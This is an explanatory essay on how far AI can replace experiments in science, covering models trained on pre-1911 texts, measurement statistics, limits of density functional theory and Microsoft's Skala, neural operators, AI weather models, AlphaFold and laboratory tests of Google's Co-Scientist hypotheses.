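Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed training an AI only on what was known up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. If it could, he said, that would be artificial general intelligence. The test is a little easier than it sounds, because by the end of 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and his first prediction for the bending of light, which was half the correct value. The AI could therefore start from his most important physical idea.

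Ordinary language models are unsuitable for this test because their training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could identify which of two rival explanations had reinterpreted the evidence, using real and invented episodes. The model chose correctly 87% of the time when it saw the original names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised. Even with disguised names, it got relativity right every time, because the formula identified the theory.

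Several people have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language report on these attempts, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained only on material written before 1900. When Hla told it about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, one of its answers was that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to the idea of light quanta, but most of its answers failed. Another team's model with a 1930 cutoff sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, apparently because some of its sources were misdated.

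These failures are weak evidence of what the best AI could do. The largest period model compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) has only 13 billion parameters, and far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models learn from. A fair test would need either a much larger historical archive or an AI that learns more from each page.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks the obstacle is more basic. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little data to find the theory by looking for patterns. Einstein had to invent new premises, which Zahavy says language models are "structurally incapable" of doing. If he is right about the data, that supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because it means a mind can work out a great deal from a few observations. His claim about language models looks weaker since May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the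 mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the study of simulated orbits, called this a real conceptual advance, though he noted that the AI was still combining ideas already in the literature.

Another approach is to disguise the data, as Panchekha did in *Can LLMs accelerate science?* Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses by analysing Tycho Brahe's existing observations. Panchekha simulated about 15,000 observations, roughly ten times as precise as Brahe's, and told an earlier version of ChatGPT Pro that they came from a "nanocircuit". After 67 minutes, it had found a good approximation built from circles, but no planetary ellipses. Panchekha then told it the answer, and after another 41 minutes it agreed that the data supported ellipses. This was a single run of an older model given a misleading label, and a current model might well succeed. Still, the data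 already contained the answer, so another experiment would not have been the obvious remedy.

### How many measurements does a small effect need?

Sometimes the answer isn't in the data because the measurements are too noisy. Suppose a chemist wants to know whether an additive improves a material, and compares samples with and without it. Individual measurements scatter around their average with a standard deviation of σ (sigma), and the smallest improvement worth detecting is δ (delta). A common rule gives the number of measurements needed in each group:

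n = 16 (σ/δ)²

The rule assumes a 5% significance level, so a useless additive would appear to make a difference 5% of the time. It also assumes 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real effect of size δ 80% of the time. With n measurements per group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To meet both conditions, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times this standard error. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × (σ/δ)², or about 16(σ/δ)².

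| Size of the effect compared with the noise | Measurements per group |
|---|---|
| Equal | 16 |
| One half | 64 |
| One tenth | 1,600 |
| One hundredth | 160,000 |

If the effect is a tenth of the noise, comparing the two groups takes about 3,200 measurements in total, and no amount of intelligence can get the same certainty from 50 measurements of the same kind. This limit matters much less when effects are large. In the Berkeley search, one promising recipe change roughly tripled the conductivity, which a chemist could probably confirm with a few repeats.

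A better reasoner could reduce the 3,200 measurements by changing the experiment. For example, the chemist could split each batch of powder and put the additive in only one half, so that differences between batches largely cancel out. If measurements of the two halves have a correlation of 0.9, the experiment needs about 160 pairs, or 320 measurements. Alternatively, if earlier work had established exactly how the material behaves without the additive, the chemist could skip that group and would need only about 800 measurements, all with the additive. Knowing more about the old material couldn't reduce the number further, because the new one still has to be measured.

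Another way is to choose a test in which the effect is larger, since doubling δ cuts the number of measurements to a quarter. Before 1919, the Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, recognised that that year's eclipse would be exceptionally good for testing Einstein's theory, because it would last a long time and the Sun would be in front of a bright star cluster. Algorithms can now make some of these choices.

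Statisticians have also combined tests since the 1920s, using what they call factorial designs. Suppose the chemist has five additives, each with an effect a tenth the size of the noise. Testing them separately would take 16,000 measurements. If their effects simply add up, the chemist can test all five with 3,200 measurements by putting each additive into a random half of the samples, independently of the others. This works less well when the additives change one another's effects, because working out those interactions takes many more samples.

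Running many unreliable tests in parallel works only if their errors are independent. If every test also shares the same error b, the typical error of the average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

More tests shrink the second term but don't change b. More plates from the rejected telescope at Sobral would mostly have made a wrong answer look more certain. The other telescope helped because it didn't have the same fault. In 1979 researchers used modern equipment and software to remeasure the Sobral plates, including the rejected ones, and got 1.87 arcseconds, close to Einstein's prediction. So better analysis can sometimes remove a shared error, but only if the original measurements contain enough information to correct it.

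Careful design stops helping when the remaining variation comes from the thing being studied. Patients differ, and a doctor can't split one patient into identical halves to compare treatments. Some tests also destroy the sample, so it can't be measured both before and after a treatment.

### Faster tests, faster machines and hedged designs

Scientists have successfully replaced slow tests with faster ones before. In the 1970s the biochemist Bruce Ames developed a test that exposes bacteria to a chemical and counts the resulting mutations. It takes a few days, compared with about two years for a full cancer study in rodents. But it misses chemicals that cause cancer without damaging DNA, and toxicologists learned how far to trust it by comparing its results with those of slow animal studies. Similarly, if an AI invented a quick substitute for a battery-ageing test, nobody would know how well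 it worked until some batteries had actually aged.

Faster equipment has precedents too, including the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early after its methods improved. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, suggesting that an AI might order a single bacterium with the genes to make every drug it wanted to test, or design bacteria that respond quickly to radio instructions. Drug companies already use engineered microbes to make individual drugs such as insulin, but a general-purpose, radio-controlled laboratory made of bacteria is conjecture. The AI would first need to run many experiments at normal speed on existing kinds of equipment to build one.

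The last substitution is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS. They say engineers programmed the satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. They also point out that engineers put far more thought into a space probe than into ordinary software, because a failed launch costs far more than a bug. Both examples show that people can manage with fewer trials when trials are expensive, although space engineers also rely on well-understood physics and a lot of testing on the ground.

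This kind of hedging gets harder as the number of unknowns grows. One yes-or-no question requires two versions of a design, but ten independent yes-or-no questions require 1,024. Hedging is easiest when switching between versions takes only a line of code. A battery company that built ten batteries with different electrolytes and kept whichever worked best would be running ten experiments.

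## Can computer simulation replace measurement?

An AI might be able to calculate an answer that nobody has measured. For example, how well a battery material conducts depends on its atoms and electrons, and Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs electrons in 1926. The equation needs only small corrections for most of chemistry. A computer that could solve it exactly for a new chloride crystal could predict many of the crystal's properties before anyone made it. But the exact calculation is far too large for any computer, so researchers have to approximate, and they often need measurements to find out how good the approximation is.

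### Why knowing the equation is not enough

Electrons repel one another, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The *wavefunction*, a complete description of the electrons, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of them. If a program represents space as a grid with K points along each of its three dimensions, one electron has K³ possible positions and N electrons have K^(3N) possible arrangements.

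One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Storing their wavefunction on even a coarse grid, with 10 points per dimension, takes 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer with a thousand times more memory could handle only one more electron. Most of these numbers are redundant because electrons are interchangeable, but the rest still outnumber the atoms in the Earth.

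In practice, chemists use *wavefunction methods* that leave out the less important arrangements of electrons. These can be extremely accurate for small molecules. But the computing time for the standard accurate method grows with the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule twice as large takes 128 times as long.

Density functional theory (DFT), which Chen and colleagues used to filter their list of battery materials, simplifies the problem much further. It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average concentration of electrons at each point in space. On the same coarse grid, the density takes 1,000 numbers instead of 10^84. Walter Kohn and his collaborators showed in the 1960s that this loses nothing in principle. But one term in their formula, the *exchange-correlation functional*, has to account for how electrons avoid one another, and nobody knows its exact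 form. Microsoft's *Breaking bonds, breaking ground* reports that sixty years of approximations have produced hundreds of functionals, and that users often use experimental data to help choose among them.

Microsoft puts the typical error of these functionals at 3 to 30 times *chemical accuracy*, which is about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). Such errors matter because a reaction's speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier it has to cross. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier changes the predicted speed about fivefold, and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 160-fold.

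### What more accuracy costs

titotal, the physicist who objected to the story about the falling apple, illustrates the cost with the *band gap*. This is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. Its width determines the colour of an LED and which part of sunlight a solar cell can absorb. titotal asked how long a computer would need to predict the band gap of any crystal to within 1%.

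The simplest common form of DFT treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, called GW, also calculates how the other electrons rearrange around each one, and its computing time grows with the fourth power. Suppose a 128-core computer needs one minute to run the simple method on 100 outer electrons, or roughly ten atoms.

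| Outer electrons | Simple DFT (cubic cost) | GW (quartic cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that the methods differ only in how the amount of computation they need grows with system size. Even with a thousand times more computing power, the quartic method could handle a system only 5.6 times larger in the same time.

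The simple method often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two. The careful GW calculations that titotal cites were much more accurate, but they were still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Running the available methods for longer would not have reached the 1% target.

A larger comparison, *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025), has since found similar results. The team calculated band gaps for materials that experimenters had already measured. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, two of the best DFT functionals were off by 0.58 and 0.82 electronvolts (eV) on average, and the most advanced version of GW by 0.30 eV. For comparison, silicon's band gap is about 1.1 eV. The team limited the advanced version to crystals with at most six atoms in their repeating unit, and even then it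 produced results for only 101 of 171 materials, because the other calculations ran out of memory or computing time.

Some of that 0.30 eV comes from mistakes in the measurements. For barium oxide, the advanced method gave 4.07 eV, while the experiment in the reference data gave 4.8 eV. Großmann and colleagues found two older experiments that gave 4.10 and 4.04 eV, and the team that reported 4.8 eV had noted signs of surface contamination. A good calculation can therefore expose a bad measurement, but the reason to trust this one is that the method agreed with dozens of other measurements.

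Agreement can also be partly luck. When Großmann and colleagues started a less computationally demanding version of GW from a more modern DFT calculation, the results got worse because two errors no longer cancelled. *Accidental accuracy and vertex corrections in GW* (2026) notes that GW's accuracy is well established for semiconductors and insulators with weak to moderate correlations. In *strongly correlated* materials, the electrons' motions depend so closely on one another that methods that start by treating them separately often fail. Many of the most interesting materials, including some high-temperature superconductors, are strongly correlated.

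### A functional learned from data

When titotal wrote about calculating band gaps in 2023, many colleagues doubted that machine learning would make the calculations more accurate. titotal thought a better exchange-correlation functional was possible, and Microsoft Research has since built one for molecules, called Skala.

*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. At each point on a grid around the molecule, a neural network receives the electron density, how steeply the density changes, and a measure of the electrons' kinetic energy. The network also combines information from different points around each atom, since the exact functional depends on more than the density at a single point. It uses all this to calculate the missing energy term. The network has about 385,000 parameters, far fewer than a language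 model.

The training answers came from wavefunction methods, which are practical for small molecules. The current version learned from about 400,000 energy differences, such as the energy needed to pull a molecule apart into separate atoms. Microsoft Research hopes that doing these computationally demanding calculations once, for small molecules, will let the functional match their accuracy on larger ones.

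Training took two stages because a DFT calculation runs in a loop. The program starts with a guess at the density, uses the functional to work out how the electrons would respond, gets a new density, and repeats until the density stops changing. With an untrained functional, the density would often never stop changing. The team therefore trained Skala first on fixed densities from an older functional, then ran the loop with Skala and trained it further on the resulting densities.

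They tested it on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 sets of chemical problems. Skala had a weighted error of 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for the best conventional functional in the comparison, and the lowest error on 32 of the 55 sets. The formula for the weighted error is

weighted error = (1 / ΣNᵢ) × Σ Nᵢ × (56.84 / Eᵢ) × errorᵢ

Here Nᵢ is the number of problems in set i, Eᵢ is the average size of the energies in that set, and errorᵢ is the average error. The formula gives extra weight to errors in sets where the energies are small, so 2.8 kcal/mol is not Skala's typical error. Its average error was 0.48 kcal/mol on one set of organic and inorganic reactions, well within chemical accuracy, but 12.68 kcal/mol on a set designed to expose a classic flaw of DFT, in which an electron wrongly repels itself.

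The gain in accuracy requires little extra computing time. The conventional functionals closest to Skala in accuracy are *hybrids*, which borrow a slow step from wavefunction methods. Luise and colleagues timed the part of the calculation that depends on the functional and found that hybrids took roughly three to six times as long as Skala. On graphics processors, Skala took at most 30% longer than a popular functional whose computing time grows with the cube of the molecule's size. On ordinary processors, it took about twice as long for small molecules, but the difference was smaller for larger ones.

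These figures are for version 1.1, which Microsoft Research presented in August 2026. According to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*, this version was trained on 2.5 times as much data as the first public one. The training data for Microsoft's first version included hydrogen to argon and four heavier elements, whereas Microsoft Research's *Skala 1.1 model* lists every element from hydrogen to xenon. But the version 1.1 training data includes little data on transition metals such as iron and nickel, which are essential to many catalysts and battery electrodes. The same page says that Skala is "not a production model" and advises researchers to test it before relying on it. Luise and colleagues acknowledge that strongly correlated systems remain an obstacle, because nobody can yet produce enough accurate training data for them.

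The training set also contains no crystals. Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues (2026) tested version 1.1 on solids in *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K*. For thirteen forms of ice, its predictions of how strongly the molecules hold together were within about 0.3 kcal/mol of a highly accurate calculation. For 15 materials with known band gaps, its predictions were off by 0.43 eV on average, about as good as widely used hybrids. In another test, however, it consistently predicted that atoms in crystals sit closer together than they do. These results are impressive for a functional trained only on molecules and atoms, but battery researchers would still need to check it on their own materials.

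More data may not fix this quickly. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) notes that accurate training data are much harder to get for solids than for molecules, and proposes a rival functional that relies more on known physics. Learned functionals also need checking, because calculations with an earlier one, DM21, sometimes failed to settle on an answer for transition metals (*Beyond the Ground State*, 2026).

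### Leaving out the electrons

Even a fast DFT calculation is too slow to follow ions through a battery material for long. A simulation of moving atoms has to advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. If each step took a minute, simulating one nanosecond would take nearly two years.

A *learned interatomic potential* avoids this by leaving out the electrons. Researchers train a model on many DFT calculations, and it then predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' positions. In most designs, each atom's contribution to the energy depends only on nearby atoms, so doubling the number of atoms roughly doubles the computing time, instead of multiplying it by eight or sixteen.

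The model inherits the errors of the calculations it was trained on. Suppose a functional makes the barrier for a lithium ion to hop to the next site 0.1 eV too low. A potential that reproduces the functional perfectly will predict a hopping rate about fifty times too high at room temperature. Training it on a million more calculations with the same functional won't correct the error, and tests against other DFT calculations won't reveal it, because those calculations contain the same error.

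A model can't learn effects that are left out of the calculations it is trained on. SandboxAQ's *AQCat25 Brings Spin-Aware Foundation Models to Real-World Catalysts* describes a dataset of 13.5 million DFT calculations of molecules on catalyst surfaces. The company accounted for magnetism in 12 elements, including iron, cobalt and nickel, because it affects how many industrial catalysts work. SandboxAQ still had to choose one functional for all the calculations, and a model trained on them will reproduce that functional's errors.

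A better functional could improve the potentials in turn. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) explains that hybrid functionals require too much computation to produce the large datasets that these potentials need. Luise and colleagues hope to carry the accuracy of wavefunction methods into Skala, and then from Skala into potentials for much larger systems. Researchers would still need to test each step, since an error in an early step would affect the later ones.

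### What is in the sample?

All these methods calculate the properties of a completely specified material, but real samples, like the chloride powders, rarely come with a complete specification. Even a tiny impurity can matter. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus makes silicon conduct more than a million times better. A simulation can explain why phosphorus has this effect, but somebody has to measure how much phosphorus is in a particular block of silicon.

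Großmann and colleagues calculated that an ideal copper sulphide crystal has no band gap, but experimenters report a gap of 1.1 to 1.2 eV. Real samples are disordered and often contain too little copper, and earlier work suggests that even small shifts of the atoms can open a gap. The calculation may therefore be quite accurate for the ideal crystal but wrong about the material in the laboratory.

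The same difficulty makes failed predictions hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues made a sodium compound that conducted far less well than their simulation had predicted. Simulations usually model ions moving through a perfect crystal, whereas a pressed powder contains small grains with gaps and boundaries between them. The shortfall could have come from the calculation, the powder or both, and finding out would take more measurements.

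### Systems that have to run their course

Chaos, one of the limits on Amodei's list, can severely restrict how far ahead a simulation can predict. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 3.3 days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by 20 days. Improving the model can remove the model's own errors but not the uncertainty about the starting conditions.

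Forecasters can still predict how likely different outcomes are by running the model many times from slightly different starting points and counting how often each occurs. Fast learned models greatly reduce the computation this takes, and for many decisions a reliable probability is enough.

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a scientific software company, argues that for some systems, no formula or AI can find out what happens after a million steps without working through all of them, even when the rules and the starting point are known exactly. He calls this *computational irreducibility*.

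Wolfram trained a neural network on 32 million examples from a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its neighbours. He then tested whether it could continue new patterns without applying the rule. The network predicted the simple regions correctly. In the complicated regions it was often roughly right but wrong in detail, and after a small mistake the rest of the prediction got worse.

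This was a small network, and a larger one might do better. The general claim also rests on a principle that Wolfram proposes rather than on a proof about any particular material. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, but simulation is still possible. A laptop can run a cellular automaton exactly in a fraction of a second. The limit matters more for real materials, because simulating a nanosecond of atomic motion takes a million steps. If no shortcut exists, making the material and measuring it may be faster.

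Scientists often don't need the details, though. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Wolfram accepts this and says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of predictable behaviour, which science has mostly concentrated on. AI could help find more of them.

### The case for replacing experiments

Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at Caltech, agrees that experiments are the bottleneck but is more optimistic. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (2026), she argues that language models which suggest more hypotheses only produce a "vastly bigger haystack". In her view, AI would do more good by making experiments unnecessary, which would require it to model physics.

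The models that Anandkumar has in mind are *neural operators*, which she helped to invent. Many physical laws are equations that relate a quantity at one place and time to its values nearby. A conventional program solves them by dividing space into a fine grid and advancing in small time steps. A neural operator instead learns the relationship between the whole input, such as the shape of a pipe, and the whole output, such as the flow inside it.

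The design starts from a fact about simple (linear) equations. Their solution u at a point x is a weighted sum over the input f at every other point y:

u(x) = ∫ G(x, y) f(y) dy

The weights G describe how strongly the input at y affects the result at x. A neural operator learns such weights from solved examples. It stacks several of these sums with non-linear steps between them, so it can also handle more complicated equations. Because it learns a relationship between continuous functions, the same model works on coarse and fine grids. Its developers can also penalise answers that violate the known equation, even on a finer grid than the training data's.

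Anandkumar says that neural operators have replaced conventional solvers in many areas, with speed-ups of four to six orders of magnitude. A simulation that used to take a day would then take between a tenth of a second and nine seconds. Engineers can use that speed to try huge numbers of designs, or to work backwards from the result they want. But the training examples usually come from conventional simulations. If a model needs 10,000 of them, it saves time only when people want many more than 10,000 answers.

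The essay's best example is a medical catheter. Bacteria can swim up the tube against the flow and infect the patient. Anandkumar's colleagues used a neural operator to simulate the bacteria and design shapes for the inside of the tube that would stop them. The new design reduced contamination about a hundredfold, and the team needed only one set of physical experiments to confirm it, instead of the usual process of building and testing one version after another.

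Under Amdahl's law, this saving is valuable because it shortens the experimental part of the project. But the problem suited simulation unusually well, for three reasons that don't apply to a new chloride powder. Engineers understand how fluids flow through tubes, the team could choose the shape freely, and a small impurity in the plastic would hardly change the result.

Anandkumar also acknowledges that models that learn only from data are typically overconfident outside the range of their examples. Some AI weather models, for instance, fail to forecast storms more extreme than any in their training data. Anandkumar proposes building in more physics. This should work best where scientists have the right equations and the difficulty is solving them quickly, but it won't show what is in a contaminated sample.

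### How accurate does a simulation need to be?

A simulation can be accurate enough to shorten a list of candidates but not accurate enough to replace laboratory tests. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials would work, and a simulation approves 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It passes 9 good candidates and 99 bad ones, so the laboratory has to test 108 materials instead of 1,000, but more than nine in ten of those will still fail.

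To skip the laboratory, researchers might want 99% of the approved materials to work. The simulation could then wrongly approve only about one in 11,000 bad candidates, a limit roughly a thousand times stricter. The rarer good materials are, the stricter the limit becomes. Luise and colleagues say that current screening often sends too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail.

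In aircraft design, simulation is accurate enough that it has replaced most of the tests engineers once used to choose between designs, though not the final test of the aircraft itself. Microsoft notes that engineers no longer have to build and test thousands of prototypes to find one good design.

Chemistry has reached a similar point for some questions about small molecules made of common elements, where Skala's errors on many reaction energies are small enough that a chemist could reasonably skip the measurement. For new battery materials and catalysts, simulation mostly narrows the list of candidates to test, since the errors are larger and the samples less predictable. Simulation is least reliable for strongly correlated materials, samples of unknown composition and detailed predictions of how chaotic systems will behave. In those cases researchers have to measure first, though a simulation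 may then help explain the result. When Microsoft first announced Skala, it wrote that scientists still used DFT mostly to interpret experiments rather than predict them.

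## Which scientific problems has AI sped up through software alone?

In mathematics, software can complete the whole research loop without waiting for physical experiments, because an AI system can write its proofs in a formal language, such as Lean, that a program can check. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of problems and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted, which helped it with harder problems.

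A loop like this can run on thousands of computers at once. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that they solved the problem within 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or more than four centuries of work for one person. The agents proved that the equations can break down, giving a fluid infinite speed. Real water is made of molecules and can't do that, so the agents found a limit of the equations without anyone having to measure water.

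OpenAI's October 2026 proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory is more closely connected to fundamental physics. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists had used it for decades without knowing whether its equations define a consistent theory in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The AI proved that they do for the "pure" version, which leaves out the quarks that the force acts on. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026).

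The proof can't show that the theory describes nature correctly. Newton's law of gravity is also mathematically well defined, but Mercury's orbit departs from it. The evidence that the strong force works as physicists think comes from particle accelerators, and the AI didn't add to it.

AI has also helped theorists with everyday calculations. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) describes how a model turned a complicated expression for an *amplitude*, which determines how likely a particle interaction is, into a short formula. But people chose the problem, and their main result would have been interesting without the formula. Physicists have since used the same approach to calculate amplitudes for gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity.

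Even in mathematics, people can become the bottleneck. Someone has to confirm that a formal statement expresses the intended question, and other mathematicians have to understand the proof before they can build on it. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a mathematical agent called Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion" in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

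AlphaFold is the best example of software replacing a laboratory measurement. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene. But Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science programme, writes that finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

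AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough in 2020, starts with a protein's amino acid sequence. It searches databases for related sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up. Suppose that in half of these proteins the 20th amino acid has a positive charge and the 85th a negative one, while in the other half the charges are reversed. The two positions are far apart along the chain, but they probably touch in the folded protein. A mutation that changed only one charge would make the two repel each other, so it would be more likely to survive if the other charge changed too.

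A neural network combines many clues of this kind to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together, and then calculates a position for each atom. It refines the result by processing it again several times. The network learned to do this from proteins whose shapes experimenters had already measured.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which it learned to assign by predicting how closely its predicted shapes would match the measured ones. Researchers generally trust the path of the chain where the score is above 70. A score below 50 often means that part of the protein has no fixed shape.

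The measured shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971. Scientific American's *Don’t Panic. AI Isn’t Coming to End Scientific Exploration* puts the number of confirmed structures in 2018 at about 150,000, out of roughly 200 million known proteins. Experimenters also supplied the structures used to test AlphaFold in CASP, a regular competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's first version won in 2018, but Kohli writes that it wasn't accurate enough to be useful. The 2020 version reached roughly atomic accuracy, and its database now covers more than 200 million proteins.

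A biologist who needs one particular structure benefits greatly, because they can now look up a good prediction instead of spending a year or more on measurements. But counting the 200 million predictions as 200 million laboratory projects saved would be misleading, because nobody would have measured most of those proteins.

Besides a protein's structure, biologists want to know how it changes shape and what it does, both of which Kohli lists as open problems. According to Scientific American, AlphaFold 2 failed to predict defects in proteins and struggled with loops, which are important in drug design. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs. Chemists still have to find out whether a molecule that fits a protein does anything useful in a cell.

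### How AI forecasts the weather

In weather forecasting, AI has mostly replaced a simulation. A conventional forecast starts with observations from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. These leave gaps, so a computer combines them with an earlier forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, a step called *data assimilation*. A supercomputer then uses the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, a few minutes at a time.

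Most AI weather models replace only the supercomputer's calculation. Developers train them on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather. A typical model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and learns to predict its state six hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it makes 40 predictions in a row, using each one as the input for the next.

AI weather models need little computation for each step of a forecast. Stanford HAI reports that one model, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. Because weather is chaotic, its details become unpredictable long before day 60, so the speed is most useful for running many forecasts to estimate how likely a storm is. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts already uses AI models in its daily work.

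In 2025 another system, Aardvark Weather, became the first AI to run the whole process from observations to forecast. It replaces both data assimilation and the simulation, but it still needs observations. A model trained on complete records of past weather but given no current observations could only describe what is normal for the season. The AI models also depend on earlier physics, because researchers made the reanalysis they were trained on by combining old observations with a conventional weather model.

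Checking a forecast takes almost no extra work because meteorologists already measure the weather every day. Developers can also leave a few past years out of the training data and test thousands of forecasts against them in an afternoon.

### Agents that propose hypotheses

Unlike AlphaFold and the weather models, which each answer one kind of question, Google's Co-Scientist is meant to suggest hypotheses on any scientific topic. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a team of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Some agents draw hypotheses from the literature, and others criticise and revise them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, sometimes through a simulated debate, and picks the better one.

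Each hypothesis gets an *Elo rating*, the kind of score that chess players have. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 400 points above its opponent should therefore win ten times out of eleven. Across 203 research goals, the ratings rose as Co-Scientist used more computing time. But a language model picks the winners, so a hypothesis can earn a high rating by looking convincing even if it is wrong. In a small test on 11 problems, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is only slightly better than the 2.5 expected if all four systems were equally good.

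Laboratory tests are more informative. The table covers several tests of Co-Scientist's ideas and one test of Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse.

| Problem | What was tested | Result | Who did the laboratory work | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How some DNA spreads between bacteria (Co-Scientist) | The top-ranked of five explanations | Correct | José Penadés's team at Imperial College London, beforehand | Mechanism confirmed by experiment |
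| Liver fibrosis (Co-Scientist) | Three drug targets | Two worked | Gary Peltz's team at Stanford | Miniature human liver tissue |
| Leukaemia (Co-Scientist) | Five drugs that experts chose from its top 30 | Three worked | Scientists working with Google | Cells in a dish |
| Leukaemia, with no earlier evidence for the drug (Co-Scientist) | Three drugs | One worked | Scientists working with Google | Cells in a dish |
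| Dry macular degeneration, a cause of blindness (Robin) | Twenty drugs in two rounds | One promising drug in each round | FutureHouse researchers | Human eye cells in a dish |

Penadés asked Co-Scientist why certain mobile pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, turn up in many species of bacteria. His team had already found the answer but not yet published it. These pieces of DNA build a virus-like shell but not the tail they need to get into a bacterium. The team had found that the shells attach to the tails of many different viruses, which let them into different bacteria. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first. It took two days, compared with most of a decade for the team.

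That comparison exaggerates the time saved, because an AI asked the same question in 2015 would not have had the team's 2023 paper. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, reports that Co-Scientist had access to that paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés said. At the time of the 2023 paper, the researchers believed that the tails had to come from viruses infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells could also use tails floating outside the cell.

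Putting the pieces together was still an achievement, and the other AI systems the team tried failed to do it. But Co-Scientist could not have established which of its five explanations was true. Think Microbe's *ay ay ay ai* quotes Penadés as saying that the other four also made sense. One of those four was new to the team, which is now working on it in the usual way.

### Drugs for livers, blood and eyes

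Peltz compared three drug targets suggested by Co-Scientist, all involved in switching genes on and off, with two others he chose after reading the literature. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers grew tiny pieces of liver tissue from human stem cells and added a protein that causes scarring. They had engineered the cells to glow when they made collagen, the main ingredient of scar tissue, so they could measure the scarring under a microscope.

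Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets prevented scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. The drug against the third target failed and was toxic, and neither of the two targets Peltz chose worked. This is encouraging, but five targets is a tiny sample. If two of the five work, dividing them at random would put both in Co-Scientist's group of three 30% of the time.

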